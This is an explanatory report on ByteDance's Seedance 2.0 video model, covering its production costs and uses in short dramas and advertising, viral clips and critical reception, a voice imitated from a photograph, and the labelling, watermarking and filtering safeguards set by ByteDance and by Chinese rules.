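Shorter clips reduce waste. If faults are equally likely at every moment and half of all fifteen-second clips are good, about 79% of five-second clips should be good. The film would then cost about $23 instead of $36, but the user would have to join twelve clips and keep the characters consistent across them.

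### Two reported savings

In February, Asia Society's *China 5* reported that one user had made a two-minute science-fiction film for 330.6 yuan, about $45. That is believable if it covers only generation. At 0.95 yuan per second, the user could have generated about 350 seconds of footage, nearly three times the length of the film, and discarded two clips out of three. But Volcano Engine hadn't published its prices yet, and the user may have paid in Jimeng points at a different rate.

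Asia Society gives no breakdown of the cost. Because the sum is exact, it looks like the charge for using the model, which would leave out the time spent on the script, prompts and editing. It may also exclude reference pictures, music and earlier experiments.

Sixth Tone reported that the model also saved time for Tang, a professional maker of AI videos, who said it had cut the work on a one-minute video from three or four days to about half a day. This is one person's estimate from the model's first week, and Sixth Tone describes her as a top Jimeng collaborator. She was presumably comparing Seedance 2.0 with older AI tools, not with a camera crew. An inexperienced user might take much longer.

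If her estimate is right, the time saved is worth more than the model costs. If a day's work costs 600 yuan, the labour for one minute of video falls from at least 1,800 yuan to 300, while the model costs about 114 yuan at the launch price, assuming half the clips are kept.

### Short dramas

Short dramas, also called micro-dramas, are cheap series with very short episodes, made mainly for phones. They are the largest commercial use of AI video in China. Producers released 128,000 of them in the first quarter of 2026, and 95% were AI productions, or about 1,350 a day, according to 21世纪经济报道's *AI视频生成成本腰斩，一季度上线12.8万部微短剧95%是AI* (2026).

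A live-action short drama often costs 400,000 to 500,000 yuan, and 钛媒体 reported that a realistic one made with Seedance costs about three quarters less. The founder of a film company that switched to AI said ordinary AI dramas cost even less, at 50,000 to 80,000 yuan including labour. He spends no more than a third of the budget on the model, because the rest has to cover wages and leave a return.

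王 uses 100 minutes as the length of a typical drama. Generating that much video at Seedance 2.0's launch price would cost about 5,700 yuan if no footage were discarded. His limit of a third of the budget, or 17,000 to 27,000 yuan, is enough to generate every second three to almost five times.

Foyege's costs are lower still. 凤凰网's *爆款AI短剧单集生成费用500至1600元，全程只用Seedance 2.5* (2026) reported that an episode uses about 40,000 credits, worth 500 to 1,600 yuan, and that Foyege, working alone, can now make dramas up to ten minutes long. At the dealer's 1.36 yuan per second, ten minutes of 720p footage would cost 816 yuan without retakes. The reported sum would cover at most two takes per shot, which hardly fits Foyege's habit of repeating shots. The episodes are probably shorter than ten minutes, or the credits much cheaper. The figure also excludes Foyege's own labor, which is more than ten hours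 a day.

Whole productions have sped up less than Tang's one-minute video. The Xi'an producer thought a skilled team could finish a 50-episode drama in about two weeks. A producer whom 钛媒体 calls Li Li said her teams had gone from about a month per drama to three weeks. Wallstreetcn notes that makers have to supply the characters, costumes, scenes and props again for each new shot, which may partly explain the smaller time savings.

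Cheaper production hasn't made the business reliably profitable. Only about 2% of dramas in China become hits, so a company making ordinary AI dramas would spend an average of 2.5 to 4 million yuan per hit. Another producer's team made five dramas for foreign audiences. Several drew 20 to 30 million views within two weeks, but the five together earned less than 200,000 yuan. If the dramas cost as much to make as ordinary AI dramas, the team lost money. By September, Li Li's company was laying off staff.

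### Advertising and online shops

Tan Dai, president of Volcano Engine, said in June that film and short dramas might be only a small use of Seedance in the long run, according to 钛媒体's *别再管豆包收费了，Seedance正在疯狂吸金* ("Seedance is raking in money"). He also rejected press reports that the model brought in more than a billion yuan a month, saying the figures were too high.

Advertisers and online shops need many short videos, often of the same product. ByteDance aimed Seedance 2.0 Mini partly at this market, as 钛媒体's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.0 mini，API将于近期上线* reported. Kickart, a marketing platform that runs mainly on Seedance models, can suggest selling points and write a script from one product photograph. It can also combine ten products with ten reference videos to make a hundred advertisements. If each advertisement and each reference video lasts fifteen seconds, the hundred advertisements would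 cost about 1,730 yuan at Volcano Engine's launch prices, excluding Kickart's charges.

Kickart's customers include the confectionery brand Hsu Fu Chi (徐福记) and the cosmetics brand 美肤宝. A Kickart product manager said the results were quite good, but gave no figures for sales or for the share of videos that customers used. Someone still has to check that each video shows the right product.

Advertisers also switch quickly when a cheaper model is good enough. A person close to ByteDance told 钛媒体 that advertising and 2D animation customers were among the first to leave Seedance in the summer. Many companies now use Seedance for realistic human performances and cheaper models for simpler shots.

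## How the model spread and what creators and critics said

Seedance 2.0 became famous through clips its users made and shared. Within five days of the first test, the model was a major topic on Chinese social media and had drawn the attention of state newspapers and Elon Musk. Outside China, the best-known clip was a fifteen-second fight between AI-generated likenesses of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise.

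### From the first testers to X

On 7 and 8 February, the clips came from the few people with early access. The audience grew on 9 February, when Pan Tianhong, founder of the film and video channel MediaStorm, reviewed the model on the Chinese video site Bilibili. He called the results "terrifying" and said traditional film and television had entered "a countdown to being swept away by an AI tsunami", Sixth Tone reported. His test with a photograph of himself helped the review draw millions of views.

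According to CGTN, Feng Ji, producer of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called Seedance 2.0 the strongest video generation model available and expected an unprecedented surge in the industry's capacity to produce videos.

Users shared clips of themselves playing basketball with LeBron James and of cats fighting Godzilla. A two-minute video on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, showed the rapper Ye (formerly Kanye West) and Kim Kardashian speaking and singing in Mandarin in a palace drama set in imperial China. Its maker must have combined several clips.

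Clips were also circulating on X by 9 February. One user shared a recreation of the animated series *Arcane* and noted that the original had cost $250 million (RTÉ, 2026). The user was comparing a clip with an entire series, whose budget also paid for designing the characters and style that the user copied.

Musk replied "It's happening fast" to a post on X that praised the model (Reuters, 2026). Reuters wrote that the model had impressed Musk, and Futu, an investment platform, reported the remark as praise. Musk may well have been impressed, but his reply commented only on the pace of progress. His company xAI makes a competing model, Grok Imagine.

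The table shows how far the clips had spread by mid-February.

| Date in 2026 | What people viewed | Reported count |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | The Seedance 2.0 topic on Weibo | More than 70 million views |
| 12 February | The palace drama on Weibo | About 1 million views |
| 13 February | The Pitt and Cruise fight on X | 1.3 million views |
| 14 February | The Pitt and Cruise fight | 1.5 million views |
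| 16 February | The Pitt and Cruise fight | More than 5 million views |

The first two figures come from Sixth Tone and Reuters. The figures for the fight come from IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt*, Slashdot's *ByteDance's Seedance 2 Criticized Over AI-Generated Video* and Inside Edition's *Uproar Over AI-Generated Brad Pitt And Tom Cruise Fight Scene* (2026). Inside Edition didn't say which websites it counted, so part of the jump to 5 million may come from copies posted outside X.

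Ynet's *China delivers another ‘DeepSeek moment’* described the model's spread abroad as an apparently coordinated wave, but offered no evidence of coordination. Ordinary sharing could produce the same pattern after a few well-known people posted.

### The comparison with DeepSeek

Chinese state media compared Seedance 2.0 to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose language model R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025. On 11 February, the day before Seedance's official launch, *Seedance 2.0 showcases both the ‘fertile ground’ and the ‘highlight moments’*, an editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times, recalled that R1 had set off a debate in the United States about a "Sputnik moment", a sudden discovery that a rival has caught up. It argued that Seedance 2.0 and similar innovations had gone further, creating "a wave of admiration for China within Silicon Valley". Beijing Daily,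 a state-owned newspaper, promoted the Weibo hashtag "from DeepSeek to Seedance, China's AI has succeeded."

The two releases differ most in openness. DeepSeek published R1's weights (its parameters), so anyone could download the model, run it and build directly on it. ByteDance keeps Seedance 2.0 on its own servers and sells access, so other developers can only use it as customers or try to imitate it.

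DeepSeek's R1 surprised people because it performed well at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. ByteDance hasn't published what Seedance 2.0 cost to develop. When people call the model cheap, they usually compare it with a film crew. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that it could produce scenes that traditionally cost a million dollars for tens of dollars. Other AI video models offer that saving too, and it doesn't show that ByteDance develops models more cheaply than its American competitors.

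Seedance 2.0 was also less of a surprise. ByteDance was already one of China's largest technology companies, and Kuaishou had released Kling 3.0 two days before the Seedance test began. Asia Society noted that on 15 February, before Artificial Analysis had fully ranked Seedance 2.0, five of the top ten text-to-video models on its list were Chinese. People who followed these rankings had good reason to expect a strong Chinese video model. Many people in Hollywood were surprised, evidently because they didn't follow them.

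The market effects also differed. DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion from American markets, according to *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead* (Gordon, 2025), whereas Seedance 2.0 is associated mainly with gains for several Chinese media and AI companies.

The comparison is therefore most accurate about sudden fame and national pride. The claim about Silicon Valley is weaker, because Musk's three words are weak evidence of widespread admiration and much of the American reaction came from Hollywood, where alarm was more common.

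### Brad Pitt fights Tom Cruise

Ruairi Robinson, an Oscar-nominated Irish director, posted the fight on X on 10 or 11 February, depending on the time zone. It shows imitations of the two actors, neither of whom took part, on a crumbling rooftop at twilight. The imitation of Pitt accuses the imitation of Cruise of killing the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the latter replies that Epstein knew too much.

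"This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," Robinson wrote in the post (quoted in Kotaku, 2026). He later said he had made the clip "as a dumb joke" and got the result within minutes, according to The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026). He also posted clips of the two men fighting a robot and Pitt fighting a zombie ninja.

Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films, responded that it was "likely over for us". He predicted that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film indistinguishable from Hollywood's. He said in The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) that he could see people throughout the industry losing jobs to the technology. He also feared that studios would find an AI screenplay cheaper than one of his, though this concerns language models more than Seedance.

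Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, wasn't worried about her job. Her social media accounts were full of Seedance clips, but she had found none of them moving or provocative and told The New York Times they were "all just garbage". She called such services "averaging machines" at best. Her view differed from Reese's partly because she was judging the clips she had seen, while he was thinking about where the technology would soon be.

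Robinson thought many people in the industry had been ignoring what was coming. He asked why the makers of a Marvel film should spend seven months simulating a tidal wave when a prompt could produce something comparable in minutes. However, a visual-effects team also has to match the wave to the surrounding shots and change details when the director asks.

The fight also brought protests and legal letters from the film industry.

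### Doubts about the two-line prompt

About a week after the post, Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in film production and visual effects, questioned Robinson's account. He argued that the clip probably started from real footage of stuntmen, with the actors' faces and a new background added. Peterson's reasons, which Redmond (2026) quoted at length in *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham*, vary in strength.

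The best evidence is a video on ByteDance's website of two stuntmen in front of a green screen. Peterson said they perform the same choreography as Pitt and Cruise. ByteDance had used the footage as a reference for an animated fight. Robinson could have done the same, in which case two lines of text could have been enough because the video would have supplied the movements. His description of the prompt would then be true but would leave out the most important input.

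Peterson also pointed out that the fighters pull their punches and react to blows that miss, as actors do to avoid injury. This is weaker evidence, because a model trained on films with thousands of staged fights would probably learn to imitate missed punches too. His argument that AI models handle shaky, handheld camera movement badly isn't decisive either, because Seedance 2.0 was much better at motion than earlier models.

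Peterson concluded that someone had generated a separate clip for each camera angle and then joined them. Multi-shot generation made this unnecessary, even if Robinson used the stunt footage. Redmond went further and accused ByteDance of faking the result, but Peterson's evidence doesn't show that ByteDance had any part in making Robinson's clip.

The doubts are partly justified. If the choreography matches as closely as Peterson says, coincidence is unlikely, and the clip is poor evidence that the model can invent a fight from two lines of text. But Peterson didn't prove that Robinson used the footage, and The Times still reported the two-line prompt in March. Even with a reference video, the model would have generated the faces, the rooftop and the lighting.

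### What creators gained and what critics disliked

Tang, the professional AI video maker who finished her work much faster with Seedance 2.0, called the model a "double-edged sword". The extra speed helps her short-video account, but her tutorial account, which is more technical, becomes less useful when beginners can get good results without much skill. She told Sixth Tone that creators would need distinctive identities and stronger original material, because experience alone was no longer enough.

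Other people objected to the clips themselves. In TechRadar's *I’ve been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don’t have to*, one reviewer complained of odd movements, characters who don't blink, stilted dialogue and a fixation on hand-to-hand combat. Carrie Marshall, in TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked* (2026), compared the viral clips to the first films, which could excite people with the novelty of a train on a screen. She recommended posts by the writer and director Zack Morrison, who called a Spider-Man clip "a screensaver" because it had no story.

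Imitation was another common complaint. In *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope*, Pulliam-Moore (2026) acknowledged that the clips looked far better than most videos from Sora, Veo and other models. He still called the model a "slop generator", partly because its most famous clips copied celebrities and copyrighted characters. He also used "slop" to mean video made without direct artistic intent, an objection that better image quality doesn't address. That objection applies less clearly to a director who plans every shot and rejects results that don't fit.

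Ynet expected a flood of low-quality videos. It compared the situation with Tomato Novel, ByteDance's book platform, which announced in April 2025 that it was removing AI-written novels, some with characters whose names changed between chapters. The number of AI short dramas in China suggests that a flood of video has already begun, though it doesn't show that the dramas are bad. Asia Society also expected a lot of slop, but it expected good work too, from talented storytellers who had lacked the means to make films.

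On 9 February PetaPixel doubted that audiences would ever connect with "dead-eyed AI characters". It noted that an AI project by the director Darren Aronofsky had attracted widespread ridicule and hundreds of thousands of views, but that some of those viewers may only have been curious about a respected director's failure. The view counts for Seedance clips are hard to interpret for the same reason.

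### Jia Zhangke's short film

The Chinese director Jia Zhangke used Seedance 2.0 to make *Jia Zhangke's Dance* for Chinese New Year. In the film, two versions of Jia discuss whether AI films are copies of human work or a new art form. One turns out to be an AI copy of the other, although the model generated both. Jia wrote that he wasn't worried about technology replacing film, because film had always developed alongside new technology and what mattered was how people used it.

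Marshall liked the film. She noticed an artificial sheen and some stiff conversation, but found it much more human than most AI videos. Pulliam-Moore found it smoother and more coherent than typical clips from OpenAI's Sora app, but noticed that people in the background disappeared. Objects moving in the foreground cover some of these mistakes, and the editing makes very short shots feel like part of longer takes. He called the film "passable" and credited Jia's skill in working around the model's limits.

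### A feature film in two weeks

The longest well-known film made with the model in 2026 is *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy about four street thieves and an artifact that gives them superpowers. The American reseller Higgsfield produced it. TechNode (2026) reported that 15 people made the film in 14 days for less than $500,000. The team also used two of Higgsfield's own models, Soul Cinema and Soul Cast, according to CGMagazine's *Meet Hell Grind, The First Feature Film*.

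*Hell Grind* premiered in Cannes on 21 May, during the film festival but outside its official programme. The A.V. Club corrected reports of a festival premiere, citing a festival spokesperson. Tubefilter's *At Cannes, ByteDance brings generative AI films into the market* reported that other Seedance films, including the shorts *The Golden Tomb Seeker* and *Series Tower*, were at the Marché du Film, the festival's official marketplace.

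For the film's first 25 minutes, the team generated 16,181 videos and kept 253 shots, or about one shot for every 64 videos. The prompts averaged 3,000 words, far more than Robinson's two lines. Each produced about 15 seconds of footage, but the finished shots average about six seconds.

Those 16,181 videos amount to about 67 hours of footage. At Higgsfield's public price of $0.30 per second, they would cost about $73,000. The whole film would cost about $277,000 at the same rate, which fits within the reported budget. The 14 days are harder to explain, because the whole film would need about 61,000 videos, or nearly 300 per team member per day. The team may have needed fewer attempts for the later parts, or the 14 days may exclude some of the work.

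Alex Mashrabov, Higgsfield's co-founder, said a comparable traditional film would cost about $50 million, but critics who saw the AI-generated film disagreed that it was comparable. JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026) called it tedious and worse than even the weakest films made by people. Barlow (2026), who saw it in London as Higgsfield's guest, wrote in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* that parts of it were fun, but that it felt more like a proof of concept than a piece of art.

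The two reviewers disagreed about the fights, which Barlow enjoyed most and JoBlo's critic found weightless. Both thought the characters looked fairly consistent, which supports Higgsfield's main technical claim. Neither found the people convincing, and both laughed at dialogue that wasn't meant to be funny. The dialogue may not have come from the video model, because the film credits human writers. JoBlo's critic suspected that they had used AI to write some lines or to translate from their own language.

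In *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, Bleasdale judged the film by its trailer. He wrote that Higgsfield needed the film only to be cheap and good enough to attract customers. He also argued more broadly that art is communication between people and that AI offers a shortcut "when the journey is the point". Mikhail Kumarov, one of the film's makers, took almost the opposite view, that AI would let more people express themselves through film. In Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, he compared the future film-maker to a novelist or manga artist who tells a personal story alone, though *Hell Grind* itself needed a team of 15.

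### Established directors

TechNode reported in May that the French director Luc Besson also planned to use Seedance 2.0, for an animated film called *The Furious Five*. The film would combine actors' performances with AI generation, without a motion-capture studio.

In July Neill Blomkamp, the director of *District 9*, released *Nightborne*, a 13-minute science-fiction horror film about a secret programme that sends dead soldiers back into combat. He generated every shot with Seedance 2.0 but licensed the faces and voices of 32 real people and used concept art by human artists, according to The Decoder's *District 9 director Neill Blomkamp releases first short film*. He plans a full-length film in the same format.

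The licences dealt with one of the main objections to Robinson's clip but didn't win over the critics. The Verge dismissed the film in the headline *Neill Blomkamp’s new zombie AI ‘film’ is just slop warmed over*. Plunkett (2026), in *If His Shitty AI Movie Is What Finally Taught You Neill Blomkamp*, called the actors and action soulless, though he declined to describe the film's faults in detail. He had always liked the robots and machines that artists designed, modelled and animated by hand for Blomkamp's films. For *Nightborne*, artists still drew the concepts, but the model did much of the rest.

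## The voice from a photograph and the limits on real people

In his review of 9 February, Pan Tianhong gave Seedance 2.0 a photograph of himself, and the model produced a video of him speaking in a voice very close to his own. He told viewers that he had supplied no recording or text, yet "the AI still knew what voice belonged to that face", CGTN reported. The model also recreated his office and showed him from behind, according to Sixth Tone. TechNode warned that scammers could use this ability to impersonate people.

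### Learned from his videos or guessed from his face

The model may have learned Pan's voice from his channel, which has plenty of public footage that includes his face, voice and workplace. If many training clips pair the same face with the same voice, the network can reduce its error by learning to associate them. It can then generate the voice from a photograph of the face without having stored a recording.

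The office is the best evidence for this explanation. Pan said he had uploaded only his face, which gives no information about his office. If the generated office matched details of the real one, those details probably came from other footage. The view from behind is weaker evidence, because a photograph taken from the front shows a person's build, hair colour and clothes.

The other explanation is that the model inferred a voice from the face. A face usually reveals a person's sex and approximate age, which narrow down the likely pitch. In *Seeing Voices and Hearing Faces* (2018), Nagrani, Albanie and Zisserman trained a network to decide which of two faces belonged to a recorded voice. The network did much better than chance, but less well when the two people had the same sex, age and nationality. *Speech2Face* (Oh, Dekel and colleagues, 2019) generated faces from voices, but these were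 typical faces of roughly the speaker's age and sex, not recognisable portraits.

A guessed voice should therefore suit many men of Pan's age. Some listeners might still take it for his because they see his face and expect to hear him. Neither CGTN nor Sixth Tone gives a measurement of how similar the voices were or says how many clips Pan made before this one.

It is more likely that the model learned from his videos, mainly because of the office. But a separate program could also have recognised him. A prompt-rewriting program like the one for Seedance 1.0, if it can interpret pictures, might recognise a well-known person and add the name to the prompt. The video model would still need to have learned how that person sounds.

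An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would upload photographs of people who have never published a video, then ask listeners to match each generated voice to the person's real voice from among several similar ones. If the model did as well for these people as for Pan, it would have to be inferring voices from appearance. That would put almost anyone at risk of imitation, whereas a model that learns voices from footage mainly threatens people who appear in many online videos.

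ByteDance could settle much of this by saying whether it trained on Pan's videos, but it hasn't disclosed the training data for Seedance 2.0. It described the footage for version 1.0 as public and licensed. "Public" could include videos like Pan's, though that doesn't prove ByteDance used them. In the launch announcement, ByteDance credited the new model's abilities partly to "extensive world knowledge" but didn't name a source for that knowledge.

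### The restrictions in the first week

Jimeng's operators announced "urgent changes" on the day of Pan's review, TechNode reported. They would no longer allow "real-human-like photos or videos to be used as reference subjects". They attributed the change to user feedback but didn't explain where the voice had come from. Jimeng and Doubao also began to require users to record their face and voice live before creating a digital avatar, which makes it harder to pass off a stranger's photograph as one's own.

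The launch announcement three days later described a less strict rule. Anyone who wanted to use a real person's portrait needed identity verification or "prior legal authorization". The second condition would, for example, let an advertising agency use the portrait of an actor it had hired. ByteDance didn't explain how it would check the authorization.

Robinson posted his video of Pitt and Cruise fighting one or two days after Jimeng announced the ban, though he may have made it earlier. The ban was on reference pictures, so it couldn't have stopped him if he used only two lines of text, as he said. It should have covered the video if he started from footage of stuntmen, as Peterson suspected. The following week ByteDance told the BBC that it was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards" against the unauthorised use of people's likenesses and intellectual property, Screen Daily reported.

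The table compares the safeguards at the Chinese launch with the latest ones that ByteDance or its partners have described.

| Safeguard | China, February 2026 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on uploads | Real people needed identity verification or legal authorization | Rules differ between services |
| Filters on prompts and clips | ByteDance gave no details | CapCut blocks prompts and reviews clips before users see them |
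| Visible marks | Chinese rules required a label | CapCut adds a visible AI label |
| Hidden marks | Chinese rules required a label in the file's data | CapCut adds a signed record and an invisible watermark |

### Checks on uploads

ByteDance was stricter abroad at first. When CapCut began offering Seedance 2.0 in March, it blocked users from making videos from any picture or clip that contained a real face. CapCut described this as a restriction for the "initial rollout". CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026), published on 31 July, omits the block from its list of safeguards. The list includes a policy against the unauthorized use of likenesses, which CapCut enforces by blocking prompts, moderating content and acting on user reports. CapCut may have relaxed the rule or just shortened the list. CapCut also limited version 2.5 to subscribers over 16.

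Companies that offer the model through their own software have different rules. Adobe's Firefly rejects references with real faces, while ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows, accepts them after a one-time verification. ComfyUI users don't need verification to upload portraits of people who don't exist. ByteDance's server examines each picture and returns an error if it detects a protected one.

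This partly answers a question that *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* raised in the spring about whether CapCut's safeguards also apply when people use the model through other companies. At least one check runs on ByteDance's servers and covers a partner's customers. ComfyUI's description doesn't show whether the prompt filters and watermarks do too.

Upload checks stop the simplest kind of impersonation, such as taking a photograph from a colleague's social media page and asking for a video of that person. They can't remove what the model has already learned. If that includes a celebrity's appearance and voice, a written prompt may be enough to produce an imitation, so the service also needs other filters.

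The check also has to distinguish a photograph of a living person from a realistic invented face. Both can look equally natural, so the check will sometimes reject an invented character or accept a real person. A stricter setting protects more real people but annoys film-makers who use AI-generated actors.

Identity verification confirms that a person took part at one moment, but it doesn't show whether later videos are truthful. A verified user could make a video of himself at a meeting he never attended.

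### Filters on prompts and finished clips

CapCut blocks prompts and source material that break its rules, which prohibit explicit and graphic content and harmful misinformation, among other things. Software reviews each finished clip before the user sees it. Automated systems and human moderators also check content before and after users upload it to the platform.

A prompt filter works best when the wording makes the forbidden content obvious, as in a request for a nude video of a named actress. A review of the finished clip can catch what the prompt didn't reveal. If a vague description produces a recognisable film star, face-matching software can detect the resemblance, but only if the system has that person's face on file. Face matching therefore offers little protection to a schoolteacher or a local politician, although a general ban on explicit content protects them from some of the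 worst abuse.

Misinformation is harder to filter, because a video often becomes false only when someone adds a claim to it. A clip of a flooded street that is harmless in a drama becomes a hoax if someone posts it with a caption giving the name of a real town and today's date. CapCut can't check that caption when it generates the clip.

The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) mentions tests by unnamed "industry observers" in which the filters still let through characters that evoked a real person or a copyrighted figure without copying them exactly. The article gives no number of attempts or success rate, so it doesn't show how often the filters failed. Near-copies are a problem for any filter of this kind because there is no clear point at which a resemblance becomes a likeness.

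### Visible labels and hidden watermarks

CapCut marks its AI videos in three ways. The first is a visible label, which viewers can read immediately without special software. But an edited copy may no longer show it.

Chatbots can struggle to recognise AI-generated videos without such a label. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on videos from OpenAI's Sora. When the videos had no watermarks, the chatbots failed to recognise 78% to 95% of them as AI-generated and sometimes confirmed that the invented events had happened, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). The chatbots weren't specialised detectors, and Seedance's videos might have given different results. But people who doubt a video may well ask a chatbot, and a wrong answer could make them more confident in a fake.

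The second mark is a record called Content Credentials, which is stored in the video file. It follows a technical standard known as C2PA. The software that makes the video records where the video came from, calculates a digital fingerprint of its contents, and signs both with a secret key. Another website can check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint. If someone has changed the video since it was signed, the fingerprints won't match.

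This record is hard to forge, but it is easy to lose because it accompanies the picture rather than being part of it. A website may drop the record when it processes an uploaded video, and a screen recording doesn't include it. A valid record is good evidence that a video came from CapCut, but its absence is not evidence that the video is real.

CapCut introduced the third mark, an invisible watermark, with the foreign release in March. Such watermarks are usually tiny changes across the picture or sound that a detector can find but people can't notice. CapCut says its watermark will help it identify videos from the model even after someone shares or alters them elsewhere. It hasn't published which alterations the watermark survives or how often the detector makes mistakes.

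Those error rates matter when a company checks many videos. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary video in 10,000, a scan of ten million ordinary videos would produce 1,000 false alarms. ByteDance can reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but then the detector will miss more altered videos.

The watermark helps ByteDance trace a clip and remove it from services it controls, but it can't stop anyone from making or posting a video. CapCut describes it as a tool for its own staff and mentions no public detector, so a journalist may have no way to check a suspicious video for it. It would also help little with the clips from February if ByteDance first used it in March, as CapCut's description suggests.

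### Celebrity clips and deceptive videos

The best-documented misuse of Seedance 2.0 is the imitation of celebrities without their consent. Sixth Tone reported that an agent for Stephen Chow, the Hong Kong actor and director, publicly asked whether fight scenes with an AI-generated Chow infringed his rights after they circulated online. RADII's *AI Gone Wild* also describes deepfakes of the martial-arts actors Jet Li and Jackie Chan, and suggests that the model probably learned from their films. That is plausible for such famous actors, but a convincing likeness doesn't prove it, because a user could have supplied a picture.

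A video that uses someone's likeness without permission doesn't necessarily deceive viewers. Robinson presented his fight as AI-generated from the start, and few people would take the Mandarin palace drama with Ye and Kim Kardashian for a real recording. Deception becomes more likely when copies circulate without the original post. Robinson's clip includes an accusation of murder against a real actor, and a viewer who sees only a few seconds may not know that it began as a joke.

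In *OpenAI’s Sora* (2025), NewsGuard tested a more serious kind of misuse on Sora 2, a former competitor of Seedance. Analysts asked it for videos supporting 20 provably false claims, including five from Russian disinformation operations, and it produced realistic videos for 16 of the 20. Seedance 2.0 can make videos at least as convincing, so whether it would produce similar results depends mainly on how well its filters recognise such requests.

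ByteDance hasn't published any figures that would answer this. Before the March release, an outside company helped CapCut test the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming, but CapCut didn't name the company or publish the results. The technical report contains detailed scores for motion and sound, but its paragraph on safety mentions only a "structured safety assessment framework" and continuing efforts to reduce risks.

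ByteDance strengthened its filters for film characters after studios complained, and some evidence suggests it later improved them further. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* says Deadline reported in August on research that found Seedance 2.5 was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. The same month, ByteDance agreed on safeguards with the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* pointed out that because the terms are secret, ByteDance could loosen the safeguards without outsiders noticing. Blocking film characters is also much easier than noticing that an uploaded face belongs to someone's neighbour, because the filter has a limited set of well-known figures to recognise.

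## Chinese rules on AI-generated video

When ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, Chinese rules already required services like Jimeng to label generated videos, verify users' identities and block illegal content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, stepped up enforcement of the labelling rules in 2026. In April it took action against three ByteDance products, including Jimeng, for failing to label AI content properly.

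### The rules in February 2026

Three sets of Chinese central government rules deal specifically with AI content. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for generating or altering text, pictures, sound or video with AI and similar technology. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect in August 2023, and the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) in September 2025. Two general laws also apply: the Cybersecurity Law, with amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Civil Code, which has governed private rights since 2021.

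| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions | Services that generate or edit content, their technology suppliers, and users | Verify users' identities, review prompts and results, label content that could mislead | Other laws set the penalty, which is heavier after serious consequences |
| Interim measures | Services for the public in mainland China, including those that work through an API | Use lawful training data, respect people's rights, remove and report illegal content | Other laws set the penalty; where they don't, a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the fault, then suspension |
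| Labelling measures | Generation services, platforms, app stores and users | Add, check and preserve labels | Other laws set the penalty |
| Cybersecurity Law | Network operators, including online services | Protect networks and data | Fines of up to 2 million yuan, or 10 million for operators of critical infrastructure |
| Civil Code | Everyone | Get consent before using a person's image or voice, with some exceptions | A court can order the offender to stop, apologise or pay compensation |

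The fines in the table are for security failures with grave consequences, such as a large data leak, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendment raised them from 100,000 yuan and 1 million yuan. A missing label rarely does that much damage, so these fines don't show what a company would pay for one. The fine in a 2025 case was much smaller. Authorities in the city of Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains after accounts on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, used AI to impersonate the businessman Yu Donglai in unauthorised marketing, according to the OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025).

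The Civil Code forbids infringing a person's image rights by using information technology to forge their image, and it gives voices the same protection. Because it protects any image by which others can recognise the person, it presumably covers a recognisable imitation that a model made without a recording, like the one of Pan Tianhong's voice. Under the deep synthesis provisions, a service that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to notify the person whose face or voice is edited and obtain their consent. Jimeng's identity checks went further than such a prompt.

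The interim measures also require companies to train their models on data from lawful sources and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. During an inspection, officials can ask a company to explain where its training data came from. ByteDance may therefore have to tell the government what footage it used for Seedance 2.0, even though it hasn't told the public.

The rules prohibit some content even if it is labeled, including fake news, obscenity, and material that endangers national security or harms the country's image. The interim measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover Dreamina's customers abroad.

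### One clip from Jimeng to Douyin

When a user asks Jimeng for a clip of a burning warehouse, Jimeng must first verify the user's identity, for example through a phone number, and review the prompt. It must also review the finished clip.

Jimeng then adds two labels. The explicit label tells viewers that AI made the video. It must appear conspicuously on the opening screen or around the player, and Jimeng may repeat it in the middle and at the end. Any file the user downloads must also contain it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's compulsory national standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), specifies how to make both kinds of label, with examples.

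The implicit label is in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the video. It identifies the clip as AI-generated and includes Jimeng's name or code, along with a reference number for the clip. The government encourages services to add an invisible watermark as well but doesn't require one.

Jimeng may provide a clip without the explicit label if a user asks for one and the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. Jimeng must keep records for at least six months. The rules contain no such exception for the implicit label.

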